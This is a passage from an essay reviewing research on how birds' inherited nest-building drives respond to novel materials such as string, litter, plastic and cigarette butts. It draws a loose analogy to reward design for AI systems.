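# How Innate Drives Cope with Materials Evolution Never Anticipated, and What That Means for AI Reward Design

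## Innate drives, new materials and how to tell whether a function survives

An innate drive is a motivation, or an internal reward signal, whose basic form comes from an animal's genome rather than its experience. Examples include hunger and the urge to build a nest before breeding. Such drives evolved among natural foods, mates and materials, but many animals now live among string, plastic, asphalt and refined sugar. Biologists have asked for more than 150 years how much of an animal's behaviour is inherited and how much is learned, and the answer matters when an old drive meets something new. People who design reward signals for AI systems face a related problem, because a trained system may also encounter conditions that its designers did not foresee.

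Felicity Muth, who studied nest building for her doctorate, sometimes wanted to stop her zebra finches from building, so she took away everything she thought they could use. The birds then piled up cat-litter pellets from the cage floor into a nest-shaped bulge and sat in it, she recalled in *Building on experience* in Scientific American.

In every case of an old drive in new surroundings, we need to ask both whether the behaviour still occurs and whether it still serves its function. The two questions are easy to confuse because in the wild the answers usually agree. Here the behaviour plainly still occurs. Whether it still serves its function is harder to say, since Muth describes birds sitting on litter but does not describe chicks hatching from it.

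A drive's "job", or intended function, is the effect for which selection favoured it. The philosopher Derek Browne points out in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* that genes specify a structure, such as a tooth or a pattern of movement, while the history of selection determines what it is for. Present usefulness is therefore only evidence about function. For nests, the evidence is good. Healy, Tello-Ramos and Hébert (2023), in *Bird nest building*, list protection from predators and weather as uses of nests, along with sexual display and practice at building.

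A cue is a perceivable feature, such as a colour or a sound, that a drive responds to because it used to accompany something useful. A consequence signal is feedback from the result of the behaviour, such as whether a nest holds together. Conditions are off-distribution when they differ from those under which selection shaped the drive or, for an AI system, from those of its training. For example, a cage containing only litter is off-distribution for a finch.

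### Why drives follow old correlations

A gene variant spreads when its bearers leave more descendants than others do. So a variant that makes some event feel rewarding can spread only if that event correlated with reproduction in the ancestors' environments. Natural selection cannot account in advance for whether that correlation will hold later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave the version of this argument that AI writers use in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay in the collection Read the Sequences. He argues that evolution did not give animals the aim of reproducing partly because early brains could not have used it. They could not foresee that eating fat now would get a child through the winter. Selection could instead build a reward for eating fatty food and leave the animal to learn which prey tastes best. Such a reward has a "long-distance correlation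 to reproductive fitness" but a short-distance one to behaviour, so a simple learner can use it. When humans became able to plan, evolution could not rebuild the whole system around a new goal, so people used planning to get the existing rewards, inventing condoms and sweets.

This explains why inherited signals can stop promoting reproduction, but not how often this happens, and in most of Yudkowsky's examples the failure is obvious. An apple, by contrast, still tastes good and feeds the person who eats it. He also counts nest building among the evolved rewards, and its outcome in new surroundings has to be checked case by case.

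Animals can keep responding to a cue after it stops being useful. Female three-spined sticklebacks normally court males with red bellies. Browne retells a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr, in which the males of one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula turned black about 8,000 years ago under pressure from predators. Given a free choice between a black male and a red one, females from that population still picked the red one five times out of six. They had had no chance to learn that red bellies mark good mates, and in their own streams the rule no longer held.

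### Nest building as instinct, and the doubts

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in *The Philosophy of Birds' Nests* (1867) that birds do not build by instinct. He thought they use the materials they meet while feeding, shape them with their beaks and feet, and copy the nest they grew up in. A rook, for example, digs for grubs among roots and lines its nest with roots. He also noticed birds taking up new materials, such as thread and worsted in place of wool and horsehair, and string and silk in the hanging nests of Baltimore orioles. House sparrows, he wrote, build a careful domed nest in a tree but a loose one in a sheltered hole. The sparrow in the hole apparently loses nothing by building less, so a reduced behaviour can still serve its function.

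Wallace argued that his opponents should raise a pair of birds from the egg in a cage, release them into a netted enclosure, and watch them try to build a nest untaught. He complained that nobody had fairly tried this experiment.

Twentieth-century opinion went the other way. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour as a product of evolution), looked for the inherited parts of behaviour. *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz* (Brigandt, 2004) describes Lorenz's account of nest building. The bird sees building material and grasps it, grasping leads to the movement that works the piece into the nest, and the bird is then ready to react to the next piece. It can build the whole nest this way without a picture of the result. Lorenz held that the instinctive parts of behaviour were rigid and that any flexibility came from learned parts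 between them, whereas most of his contemporaries thought that experience could modify an instinct.

Ethologists called such a rigid piece a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped movement that is common to the whole species and set off by a particular stimulus. Their standard example is a greylag goose retrieving an egg that has rolled out of the nest. Intropsych's *Konrad Lorenz* quotes a description of the movement. The goose stretches her neck fully and waddles low towards the egg. When the underside of her beak touches it, she slowly draws her neck back and rolls the egg home, moving her beak from side to side as the egg wobbles. Lorenz found that if he took the egg away as she reached for it, she completed the retrieval with nothing there.

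If the egg merely slips away, though, the goose goes back to the nest, sees it still lying outside, and starts again. A cue that stays in view until the egg is back would produce this repetition even if she had no goal, although Browne names persistence after interruption as one mark of purposive behaviour. She can recover her egg reliably without any grasp of what recovery is for, as long as the cue keeps appearing at the right times.

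In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked the word "innate", arguing that every behaviour develops through the organism's continual interaction with its surroundings, so no trait simply unfolds from the genes. Verplanck's 1955 title, *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, reflected a general unease about the distinction. Lorenz conceded much of this in 1965. He agreed that no whole behaviour is innate, but insisted that its fit to the environment can come only from natural selection, individual learning or both. On this weaker but more useful view, calling a drive innate means that learning does not explain its basic form, which leaves plenty of room for learning about its objects.

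People continued to believe that birds build nests by instinct after the theory behind that belief had lost support. Healy and colleagues suggest that the belief lasted because some hand-reared birds built nests without being taught, and because researchers had long studied nests instead of the behaviour that makes them. In *What Can Nest-Building Birds Teach Us?*, Breen, Guillette and Healy (2016) reviewed nearly 150 years of observations and experiments. They concluded that instinct alone cannot account for the data, because birds change where they build and what materials they use after their own successes and failures.

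Some of Breen and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the rest. They report that the size and shape of 93 weaverbird nests showed low repeatability, meaning that nests by the same male resembled each other hardly more than nests by different males (0.21 in one species and 0.07 in another, where 1 would mean perfect consistency). They take this as evidence against a genetic template, but a template shared by every male would also give a low figure, since there would be few lasting differences between males to detect. They also acknowledge that variation in nests does not prove learning. *The Neophobia Hypothesis* (2025), a study of how decorated nests affect predators, still holds that in most birds the choice of nest material seems to have a strong genetic basis.

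### Separating the inherited from the learned

The oldest method is the one Wallace asked for, which is to rear animals without experience. Experimenters can't remove all experience, but they only need to remove any that could teach the behaviour in question. The results differ by species. Breen and colleagues describe hand-reared American robins that had mud, grasses and rootlets for two years but never made a normal nest, though they used a basket when one was available in the third year. Canaries without early access to nesting material built complete nests. Jegstrup, Vestergaard and Vach (2005), in *Nest-building behaviour in male rats from three inbred strains*, found that male rats that had never had nesting material also built complete nests when given a box, straw and wood wool.

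The most informative case is the village weaverbird, whose males weave a hanging nest from strips of fresh grass or palm leaf. Collias and Collias, in *The Development of Nest-Building Behavior in a Weaverbird* (1964), took about fifteen chicks from their nests before their eyes opened and reared them by hand without nest material. When the birds were seven to ten months old, the researchers gave seven of them equal numbers of toothpicks in six colours. The birds chose green 56% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. Given green vinyl strips that differed only in flexibility, four of the males picked up the more flexible ones 427 times and the stiffer ones 287 times. They also preferred longer strips.

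In their first week with palm strips, however, the hand-reared males did not fasten a single stitch. Some weeks later, three of them wove in 26% of the strips they carried, compared with 62% for three males that had grown up with grass. After three months of practice, the figures were 52% and 77%. The hand-reared birds could already make many of the movements needed for weaving, but not in an effective order. They let go too early, or pulled out a strip they had just pushed in. One male wove 36 stitches over five days and undid every one.

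So a weaverbird seems to inherit a preference for certain materials and a set of movements, and to learn how to combine them. The groups were tiny, though, and the deprivation was incomplete, because the hand-reared birds kept trying to weave their own and each other's feathers, many of which are yellow-green. The colour preference was also only partly present at the start. In four of the males, green rose from 38% of choices in the first two days to 79% by the fifth and sixth.

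Choice tests reveal more when the experimenter also varies the animal's earlier experience. In *The Role of Experience in the Nest Building of the Zebra Finch* (1965), Sargent raised finches in nests of brown, green or red burlap, then gave them two colours for their own first nests and counted the strands they used. Given brown and green, birds from brown nests used 18% green, while birds from green nests used 43%. Growing up in a red nest made no difference, and nearly every pair favoured brown. Sargent concluded that experience shifts the choice only within limits set by an inherited bias. Breen and colleagues summarise the study as showing no effect of rearing colour, although Sargent's counts show some effect for green. However, each percentage comes from only three pairs, and Sargent's statistics treat every strand as a separate decision. Later experiments that Breen and colleagues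 cite found no preference for the colour of the nest the birds had grown up in.

Muth manipulated the outcome of breeding as well. She let each male show whether he preferred green or brown hay, then gave him only one of the two for a full nest. She let half the pairs raise chicks and removed the eggs of the other half. Males that had built with the colour they disliked came to prefer it if they raised chicks, but still disliked it if they lost their eggs. Males that had built with their preferred colour still preferred it even after losing their eggs, and nobody has a good explanation for that. Because Muth decided which nests failed, the difference cannot be due to good parents having already preferred better material. But the colour of the hay had not affected whether the eggs survived, so a consequence signal can change a preference for a feature that did not cause the outcome. Experiments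 with string of different stiffness avoid this problem, since the material itself makes building easier or harder.

Field studies rarely have that control. Chapman, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The role of personal reproductive experience on nest building*, compared 111 nests of wild blue tits with the nests the same females had built the year before. Females that had raised at least one chick were more likely than those that had failed to use less fur and feathers in their next nest. This agrees with the cage experiments, but the researchers did not assign the failures, and a bad year or a weak mate could have caused both the failure and the later change. Chapman and colleagues also note that the materials around a bird limit what it "can" build, which may hide what it "would" build in ideal conditions.

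To tell whether a bird prefers a material, researchers need to compare what is in the nest with what is available nearby. Rydgren, Indreeide and colleagues (2023), in *Nest building in titmice Paridae*, compared the moss in 18 great tit nests with the moss in 167 plots on the forest floor within 20 metres. Three highly branched mosses were more abundant in the nests than on the ground, and three other kinds were scarcer, so the tits were choosing. In the white stork nests of *Factors determining the occurrence of anthropogenic materials in nests*, plastic string was the most common debris, at 38%, but it made up 83% of the debris nearby. Counting nest contents alone would therefore have wrongly suggested a preference for string. Foil made up 33% of the debris in nests and only 8% of the debris nearby. When the researchers tested the two stages of breeding separately, the bias towards foil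 and away from string was clear while there were chicks in the nest, but not at the egg stage. Even a firm preference doesn't show whether the bird inherited it or learned it.

### New in what respect?

A material that is new to us may be familiar in every respect that a drive responds to, and an animal that handles it well has not coped with much novelty. The vinyl strips that Collias and Collias gave to weaverbirds were a new substance, but they were long, green and flexible, and weaverbirds have judged strips by length, colour and flexibility for as long as they have woven. Similarly, the string that Wallace's orioles found was like the hairs and plant fibres they had always worked with. Any claim that a drive survived something new therefore has to name the property that was new.

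Telling whether a function survives a new material also requires knowing what the relevant property does. Some features of a material attract the builder, while others make the nest work. Fresh grass usually has both, since a green strip tends to be flexible, and Collias and Collias took the colour to be the bird's key to suitable material. Green toothpicks have the colour without the flexibility, yet the young males they studied picked them up and tried to weave them. Experienced adults ignored such objects when they could get normal materials. A supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural one does, exaggerates the attractive feature without a matching gain in function. Muth's litter pellets were small, loose and easy to carry, like bits of grass, but they lacked the length needed to hold together in a heap.

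## Zebra finches that learn which string builds a better nest

Muth's finches piled up litter because she had left them nothing better, but an experiment that offers two usable materials can show whether a bird learns to choose between them. Most such experiments use zebra finches, small Australian songbirds whose males gather the nest material. In the wild they usually build hollow balls of stiff, dry grass stems. In a cage they will build with paper, wool, coconut fibre or string, and if an experimenter removes a finished nest, the male starts another almost at once, as Healy notes in *Adding the neuro to cognition*.

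### Stiff string and flexible string

Bailey, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Physical cognition*, tested whether experience affects a male's choice between two kinds of off-white cotton string. Both were 2.5 mm thick and cut into 15 cm pieces, but one was polished and slightly stiffer. When the researchers hung a piece over a wire, the ends of the stiff string stayed 12.5 cm apart and those of the flexible string 11.5 cm. String is new to the species, but finches that build with grass already deal with differences in stiffness.

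The researchers began with 24 pairs of adults that had never bred. Each male received a nest box and up to 100 pieces of either flexible or stiff string, about half the minimum needed for a nest with a roof. He then got 25 pieces of each kind, and the researchers counted the first ten pieces he took to the nest. The 13 males that had started with flexible string chose stiff string 88% of the time, compared with 49% for the 11 that had started with stiff string.

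Bailey and colleagues call the 11 males that started with stiff string indifferent. That is true of their average, but most of these birds probably had a clear preference, though not all for the same string. The standard error was 12 percentage points, which for 11 birds implies a standard deviation of about 41 points, not far below the largest possible. Only three of all 24 males split their choices evenly or six to four.

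The difference between the groups could also have another explanation, because nobody tested the males before they had handled any string. Finches may prefer stiff string from the start and also like a change from whatever they have just used. Both tendencies would favour stiff string in males that began with flexible string, but they would cancel out in the others, producing roughly the same figures without any learning about structure.

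The next experiment makes that explanation less likely. The same males built a complete nest with one kind of string, and the researchers gave half of them the kind they had preferred. When the males chose again after breeding, they took stiff string 89% of the time on average, up from 70% before. The increase was about 20 percentage points for males that had just built with stiff string and 18 for those that had used flexible string. If the males liked change, those that had built with stiff string should have chosen it less often afterward.

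The 89% figure averages males with different histories. The preference was strongest in males that had built with flexible string both times and weakest in those that had built only with stiff string. Males that had put more pieces of either kind into their nests also shifted further towards stiff string. That looks like an effect of practice, although the males chose how much to build. No group spent the same weeks without building, so age or repeated testing may have contributed.

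Stiff string was probably more efficient for building a roof, but the experiment did not show that it made a safer nest for eggs. Fourteen males built a roof out of string. The six with stiff string had used an average of 469 pieces when a roof first appeared, and the eight with flexible string had used 800. This comparison includes very few birds, and the difference only just reaches the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). Another seven males got a roof by piling up string until the nest reached the top of the cage, in some cases 39 cm above the floor. Over all the nests, the males used similar amounts of the two strings, 607 pieces of stiff and 700 of flexible. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what makes a good nest for a zebra finch.

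### What the young males could show

Bailey and colleagues then tested the sons of these birds. From about 40 days old until they matured at 90 to 100 days, 30 young males lived in group cages with nest boxes and one of the two kinds of string. For half of them, it was the same kind as the nest they had hatched in, and for the other half it was different. Each male then got a mate and could choose between the two strings for the first time. The 28 males that took enough pieces chose stiff string 84% of the time, and neither the nest they had hatched in nor the string in their cage made a clear difference.

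This could mean that finches inherit a preference for stiff material, or that two months with either kind of string is enough to teach it. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because every male had lived with string and nobody had tested him beforehand. The paper's abstract nonetheless reports that juvenile experience of either string "increased" the preference for stiff string, which would require an earlier measurement. To find out, researchers would need a group of males that reached maturity without any building material. The adults that had started with stiff string averaged only 49%, which is some evidence against a strong inherited preference. However, they came from a pet shop and another university, and nobody knows what material they had handled before.

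Sons did not share their fathers' preferences, and brothers were no more alike than unrelated males. So there is no sign of inherited differences between families. As with the weaverbird nests, this does not rule out an inherited preference that all the birds share.

Finally, each young male built with up to 100 pieces of one kind of string and chose again. Those that had built with flexible string now chose stiff string 92% of the time, compared with 77% for those that had built with stiff string. The adults differed in the same direction. However, the young males that had built with stiff string now chose it slightly less often than the young males had on average at the start, so a liking for change may still partly explain the result.

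| What the males had done before the choice | Males | Stiff string in first ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Adults that had started a nest with flexible string | 13 | 88% |
| Adults that had started a nest with stiff string | 11 | 49% |
| The same adults after a complete nest of either string | 24 | 89% |
| Young males before their first nest | 28 | 84% |
| Young males that had started a nest with flexible string | 13 | 92% |
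| Young males that had started a nest with stiff string | 13 | 77% |

### Feedback from building

Bailey and colleagues expected males to favour whatever string they had used to raise chicks, but males that raised chicks in flexible nests later preferred stiff string as much as the others did. Overall, males that had raised chicks chose stiff string 88% of the time, and males that had failed chose it 92% of the time. On its own, this is weak evidence that breeding success has no effect, because only six males had failed, the researchers had not caused the failures, and the preference was already so strong that it could hardly increase.

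The timing is better evidence. Males that had used different strings already made different choices after at most 100 pieces, before there could be a roof or any chicks. Anything they had learned about the string must therefore have come from handling it and building with it. Perhaps a flexible piece is harder to push into place, slips out more often, or adds less to the height of the wall. Bailey and colleagues suggest that males respond to the effort a nest takes, but they did not measure which part of the work made the difference. They also did not offer a third material, so it is unclear whether the birds had learned that stiffness is useful or only that one particular string was.

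Other experiments suggest that finches learn from handling material. Muth, in *Investigating the role of cognition in nest construction in birds*, gave them long and short pieces of material and nest boxes with entrances of two sizes. The birds could choose the length that suited the entrance, and their choices and handling changed with experience. Whittaker, Nolet-Mulholland and colleagues (2023), in *Zebra finches have style*, found that experienced birds used less material than beginners and built nests that varied less in shape.

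Easier building could help a wild finch reproduce. Bailey and colleagues point out that a male that needs fewer pieces makes fewer trips, spends less energy and may meet fewer predators, and his mate can lay sooner. Healy (2025) gives some direct evidence from captive finches in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*: those that built with more pieces of a material that took more effort to use produced fewer fledglings. The ease of building, which the finch notices at once, stands in for later reproductive success, as in Yudkowsky's example of fatty food.

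### When raising chicks changes the choice

In Muth's males, by contrast, successfully raising chicks reversed the preference for one colour of hay. That preference had been strong, since almost all of them had at first taken ten strands of a single colour, she wrote in Scientific American.

Camacho-Alpízar, Eckersley and colleagues (2021), in *If it ain't broke don't fix it*, also found that breeding success affected which materials birds used, here with materials that differed in structure. They had 27 pairs build a first nest of coconut fibre, then let 14 pairs raise chicks and took the eggs from the other 13 a week into incubation. For the second nest, every pair got 22.5 grams of coconut fibre and 200 pieces of white cotton string, with more if it ran out. The typical pair that had raised chicks used all of the first batch of fibre and 43% of the string, while the typical pair that had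 lost its eggs used 72% of the fibre and 46% of the string.

So success made the birds use more of the familiar material, but failure did not make them switch to the new one, although the researchers had predicted that it might. They suggest that practice is one reason, since a bird that has built with coconut fibre knows how to handle it. Both groups finished the second nest faster than the first, in 4.5 days on average instead of 6.5. The string also may not have been entirely new to the birds, since all of them had handled coloured jute string in another experiment between the two nests. Nobody measured which material the birds preferred at the start, so the experiment shows a difference between the groups but not how much either group's preference changed.

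These findings can be reconciled if a male learns from whichever consequences differ between the materials he has used. Stiff and flexible string differ as soon as he starts to build. Green and brown hay handle the same way, so only breeding success can distinguish them. The finches with coconut fibre had built a whole nest from one material and none from the other, and raising chicks gave them a reason to stay with what had worked. Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues similarly suggest that Muth's unsuccessful birds did not switch colours because they had handled both and found no structural advantage in either.

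This account is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly. In a direct test, males would build with stiff or flexible string and the researchers would decide which pairs lose their eggs. Without that test, it's possible that breeding success affected Bailey's birds too, but their strong preference for stiff string hid the effect.

Breeding success also affects how much material birds use, though not always helpfully. *It's not all about temperature* (Edwards, Shoot and colleagues, 2020) describes zebra finches that built their first nests at either 14°C or 30°C. Birds in the cold room used more string, and Healy reports that nests with more string were warmer and more likely to produce live young. The researchers then moved some pairs to the other temperature for a second nest. Pairs that had failed used more string the second time and were then more likely to succeed. Pairs that had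 succeeded used the same amount as before, whatever the temperature. Repeating what worked is a good rule only while conditions stay the same, and a pair that had succeeded in the warm room did not add insulation when it moved to the cold one.

Wild birds show some of the same patterns. Alexander, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Previous reproductive success informs nest-building decisions*, found that a blue tit's earlier success or failure helps predict how it builds the next year. In Healy's summary, successful birds add insulation sooner than unsuccessful ones and keep that timing in their next nest. Unsuccessful birds vary in their timing, and those that add insulation earlier than before are more likely to raise young. Here too, healthier or better-fed birds may simply have built earlier and bred better. Mountain chickadees do not seem to change nest size after success or failure.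 Healy suggests that a single measurement of height may miss decisions the birds make over days or weeks of building.

### Learning from other birds

A male building his first nest can't learn from his own results, but he can watch others. Guillette, Scott and Healy (2016), in *Social learning in nest-building birds*, measured how long inexperienced males spent handling pink and orange string. Each male then watched an experienced male in the next cage build with the colour the observer had handled less. The demonstrator's cage also held string of the other colour, tied to the wall, so the observer saw both.

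Eight of the observers had shared a cage with the demonstrators for nine months. Before the demonstration, the typical male in this group spent only 9% of his handling time on the demonstrated colour, but all of the first 25 pieces he later put in his nest were that colour. The ten males that watched strangers kept to their original colour. Seven of them touched the demonstrated colour first, so they had apparently noticed what the strangers were doing, but only three put it in the nest first. In an earlier thesis, Muth found no evidence that finches learn about material from one another, so the effect may well depend on who is watching whom.

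The University of Alberta's *Experiences in early adolescence determine how birds build their first nest* (2020) reports that young finches later preferred a colour of material they had handled as juveniles, but only if an adult had been present at the time. This may also be relevant to Bailey's young males, who shared a room, though not a cage, with a pair of adults that served as song tutors.

Apart from the small effect in Sargent's counts, the nest in which a finch hatches seems to have little influence on its later choices. Muth and Healy, in *Zebra Finches build nests that do not resemble their natal nest*, varied the colour of the nests in which pairs raised their chicks and tested the chicks as adults. The birds showed no sign of preferring the colour they had grown up in. Bailey's young males likewise chose stiff string whichever kind they had hatched in.

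Breen, Bonneaud and colleagues (2019) tested whether zebra finches can learn from a nest without seeing its builder. In *Social learning about construction behaviour via an artefact*, they showed males an empty nest made of the colour they liked less. Afterwards, the males as a group had no preference. But 12 of the 19 kept their original colour, five switched and two became undecided, so the group average mostly reflects a minority that copied. In a control experiment, seven males shown an empty cage kept their preferences, although the researchers compared each group with chance, not with the other group. A follow-up, *What is a nest*, suggests that the effect was so weak because a zebra finch has to learn what a nest is before it can learn from one. Finches that had first had the chance to associate other birds with their nests used more of the colour they saw in an empty nest, and finches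 without that experience did not.

In most of these experiments, colour did not affect the nest's structure. Copying could therefore spread a useless or even harmful material as readily as a good one, but two recent experiments point to limits. Self, Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches*, placed 77 inexperienced pairs, one at a time, among four pairs that were incubating eggs in blue or yellow nests. Males with weak colour preferences were more likely to adopt the majority's colour than males with strong ones, who resisted it. Males often picked at the majority's material first and then built with their own favourite. Further work from the same laboratory, described in *From a Connecticut garden to a Canadian laboratory*, found that these colour preferences remain stable over time in both sexes.

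In *Dynamic strategic social learning in nest-building zebra finches and its generalizability*, Breen, Eckersley and colleagues (2025) tested whether finches copy others when their own experience has been bad. They varied the quality of the material or the outcome of breeding, showed each male another builder and recorded what he chose next. Males that had built with low-quality material were more likely to take the demonstrated material, especially as their first choice. The researchers then fitted a learning model to the choices, with two parameters for learning from one's own results and two for learning from others. Simulations with the fitted model came close to the real birds' behaviour. In further simulations with different payoffs, however, the payoffs affected the simulated birds' use of the demonstrated material more than dissatisfaction did. If real finches behave this way, their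 own results would still partly control what they copy.

### Weaverbirds that become harder to please

Experience can also make a bird accept fewer materials. Young village weaverbirds will try to build even with toothpicks, but Bailey and colleagues recount that experienced ones refused toothpicks, string and raffia even when they had no natural material.

Refusing toothpicks is easy to understand, since a bird cannot weave with them. Refusing raffia is harder to explain, because raffia is a palm fibre and village weaverbirds weave with strips of palm leaf. An experienced bird may be turning down something that could have made a nest. For a wild weaverbird, refusing raffia may still be sensible if fresh grass is nearby and a bad nest would waste the season. If the grass were gone, the same selectiveness would leave it with no nest. A young bird, being less selective, could at least try the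 raffia and find out whether it works.

Weaverbirds may narrow their choices so much more than zebra finches because weaving demands more of the material. A male weaverbird must knot and thread each strip, whereas a finch can make a usable heap from many kinds of stems. Handling the strips also takes practice. Muth found that wild southern masked weavers generally used more loops to attach the first blade of grass as they built more nests. But no experiment has given the two species the same test, and they differ in many ways besides building technique.

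### What a zebra finch must at least inherit

None of these experiments isolated the inherited part of nest building, so any account of what it includes is inference. It seems to include at least an urge to collect things and put them at a nest site, and some of the movements for doing so. It must also include a rough idea of what counts as material, broad enough to include string and litter. The bird's preferences among materials seem specific to nest building. In *Colour preferences in nest-building zebra finches*, males that strongly preferred one colour of nest material, usually blue, did not generally prefer food of that colour.

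A male cannot learn that stiff string is better unless he already responds differently when building goes well, and he cannot have learned that response from the string. The response might be specific to nests, such as satisfaction when a piece stays where he pushes it, or it might be a general dislike of effort combined with some way of registering that the nest is finished. Bailey's results fit either explanation. The effect of breeding success requires a further link, because raising chicks has to change how a male responds to material he collected weeks earlier.

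A bird may not need a full mental template of the finished nest to build it. Guillette told Bay Nature, in *The intelligence of bird nests*, that such a template could be innate, but that a bird would still need cognition to compare its work with it. The males that built a roof of string and those that built a tower up to the cage roof both ended up with cover overhead. This might suggest a shared goal, or the tower builders may just have kept building until they ran out of room.

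This would be enough for a finch to start building with a material that no finch had met before and to improve with practice. The nest would work as long as materials that are easy to build with are also safe for eggs and chicks. But a male could not learn from building that a string that holds the wall together well would tangle round a chick's leg three weeks later.

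## City birds that build with cigarette butts, hair, twine and metal spikes

Wild birds have built with string and other litter for many generations, so researchers can study in the field what happens to their chicks. In *Why do some bird species incorporate more anthropogenic materials into their nests*, Jagiello, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) gathered 75 papers covering 34,608 nests. They found human-made material in the nests of 176 species, on every continent except Antarctica. Of the 855 items in those papers, 58.5% were plastic and 19.7% were cloth. The most common plastics were string and rope, followed by sheets of foil or film.

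Jagiello and colleagues kept only papers that reported on litter in nests in detail, so these totals can't be used to estimate what share of all nests contain it. Two surveys they cite are better evidence of the trend. In Australian museum collections, the share of nests containing human-made material rose from 4% in 1832 to nearly 30% by 2018. In a Danish colony of kittiwakes, a kind of gull, the share rose from 39% in 1992 to 57% in 2005.

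The simplest explanation is that birds use whatever material is nearby. When researchers changed the supply of natural and artificial material around a colony of black-faced spoonbills, the contents of the nests changed. Many common artificial items also resemble natural materials, but Jagiello and colleagues point out that nobody has tested how similar the two look to a bird. Some birds also bring foam and glass to their nests.

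Availability alone does not explain which materials birds use. Black kite pairs with more white plastic in their nests held better territories and fledged more chicks. When researchers added plastic to the nests of pairs on poor territories, those pairs removed it. Jagiello and colleagues interpret the plastic as a signal of the nest owners' quality.

So finding litter in a nest does not show why the bird collected it or whether it helps the chicks. Researchers have come closest to answering both questions for cigarette butts.

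### Fewer parasites in nests with more butts

House finches and house sparrows in Mexico City pull apart cigarette filters and line their nests with the fibres. Smoked filters retain nicotine, which tobacco plants make to deter animals that eat them and which poultry keepers have used against parasites. *Incorporation of cigarette butts into nests reduces nest ectoparasite load* (Suárez-Rodríguez, López-Rull and Macías Garcia, 2013) tested whether the fibres also keep parasites out of wild nests.

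Researchers collected 57 nests from a university campus after the chicks had left. Nearly nine in ten contained cigarette butts, with an average of eight in sparrow nests and ten in finch nests. The more butt fibre a nest contained, the fewer mites it had. This correlation alone doesn't show that the butts reduced the mites, because healthy parents might collect more lining and also carry fewer mites.

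The researchers therefore also put heat traps in 55 nests. Each trap had two small heaters, kept at 37°C to attract parasites and covered with sticky tape. They attached fibre from a smoked or an unsmoked filter and left the trap for 20 minutes. Fewer parasites reached the smoked fibre. In nests with eggs, the unsmoked fibre caught more than twice as many on average, according to a news report in Nature. Something the smoke left in the filter must have kept the parasites away, most likely nicotine.

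Rodríguez Suárez and colleagues did not call this self-medication because, they wrote, the birds would have to collect butts for their effect on parasites, and that effect would have to improve the birds' own survival or breeding. The finches might just like soft fibre that keeps eggs warm, and get the protection by accident.

### Adding ticks to see what the finches fetch

Researchers can study why a bird collects cigarette butts by changing the number of parasites in her nest and recording what she brings back. Suárez-Rodríguez and Macías Garcia (2017) did this with 32 house finch nests in *An experimental demonstration that house finches add cigarette butts*. Just after the eggs had hatched, they replaced each nest's lining, which held most of the butts and ticks, with a cup of felt.

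They then put 70 live ticks in each of ten nests and 70 dead ticks in each of another ten, and shook an empty vial over the remaining 12. After the chicks had fledged, the nests with live ticks contained an average of one and a quarter new butts, while those with dead ticks or no ticks contained none, according to The Economist's *Some birds use discarded cigarettes to fumigate their nests*. Since dead ticks had no effect, the finches were not responding to just any small objects in the lining, although the alcohol that killed the ticks may also have removed their smell.

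The researchers chose at random which nests got live ticks, so better parents or a nearby ashtray cannot easily explain the difference. The experiment is therefore evidence about the birds' motive for collecting butts, whereas the mite counts and heat traps showed only what butts do once in a nest. A finch could have such a motive without understanding what nicotine does. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *These Finches Have a Brilliant Strategy For Fighting Off Ticks*, the researchers suggest that finches may learn to associate the smell of butts with relief from parasites. An inherited tendency to fetch strong-smelling material when ticks bite would produce the same result.

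Alternatively, a female with ticks in her nest may want more soft lining of any kind. Offering smoked and unsmoked butts together would help rule this out, since they are equally soft. Rodríguez Suárez and colleagues proposed such a choice test in 2013.

The biologist Jerry Coyne was not convinced. In *A health benefit of cigarettes* (2017), on his website Why Evolution Is True, he noted that the finches with live ticks had added only about 0.2 grams of fibre on average. Finch nests on the same campus had held about 3 grams in 2011. The amount of fibre in a female's old lining was the best predictor of how much she added, and the ticks had a weaker effect. The link between old and new fibre might reflect a lasting individual taste for butts. Suárez-Rodríguez and Macías Garcia suggest that it might also reflect past infestations. They counted the ticks in the old linings, but Coyne complains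 that they did not check whether the nests with more ticks also had more butts.

### Do the chicks benefit?

A bird could respond to ticks by fetching butts even if the butts didn't help her chicks. Glądalski, Norte and Bartos tested whether butts help chicks in a study near Łódź, Poland, published in Animal Behaviour in 2026. They used 33 blue tit nests in a park and a forest. They left some nests as they were, added two smoked filters to others on the fifth and tenth days after hatching, and on the same days replaced the rest with sterilised nests of moss and cotton wool.

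On day 13 they took blood from the chicks. Parasites that feed on a chick can lower its level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. For example, *Drivers and consequences of nest ectoparasite pressure in tit nestlings* reports signs of anaemia in chicks from nests with more blowflies. The Łódź figures below come from PetBook's *Bizarre Behavior! Blue Tits Use Cigarette Butts for Nest Building* (2026).

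| | Untouched nests | Nests with added butts | Sterile nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin (grams per litre) | 114.8 | 128.3 | 138.9 |
| Red cells as a share of blood volume | 40.4% | 44.2% | 44.3% |
| Wing length | 38.8 mm | no clear difference from untouched nests | 40.4 mm |
| Parasites after fledging | most | slightly fewer | almost none |

Chicks in the sterile nests did best, which suggests that parasites were harming the others. Adding butts raised haemoglobin by more than half as much as sterilising the nest did, but hardly reduced the number of parasites. Even the drop in blowfly larvae just missed statistical significance. Perhaps nicotine stops some parasites from feeding without killing them. The researchers also counted parasites only after the chicks had left, so they may have missed an earlier difference.

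The experiment had no group with unsmoked filters, so the extra fibre itself could have helped, for instance by keeping the chicks warmer. The researchers also put the butts in the nests themselves, so the results don't show whether blue tits choose butts for this purpose, even if the chicks benefit from them.

### The older habit of adding plants

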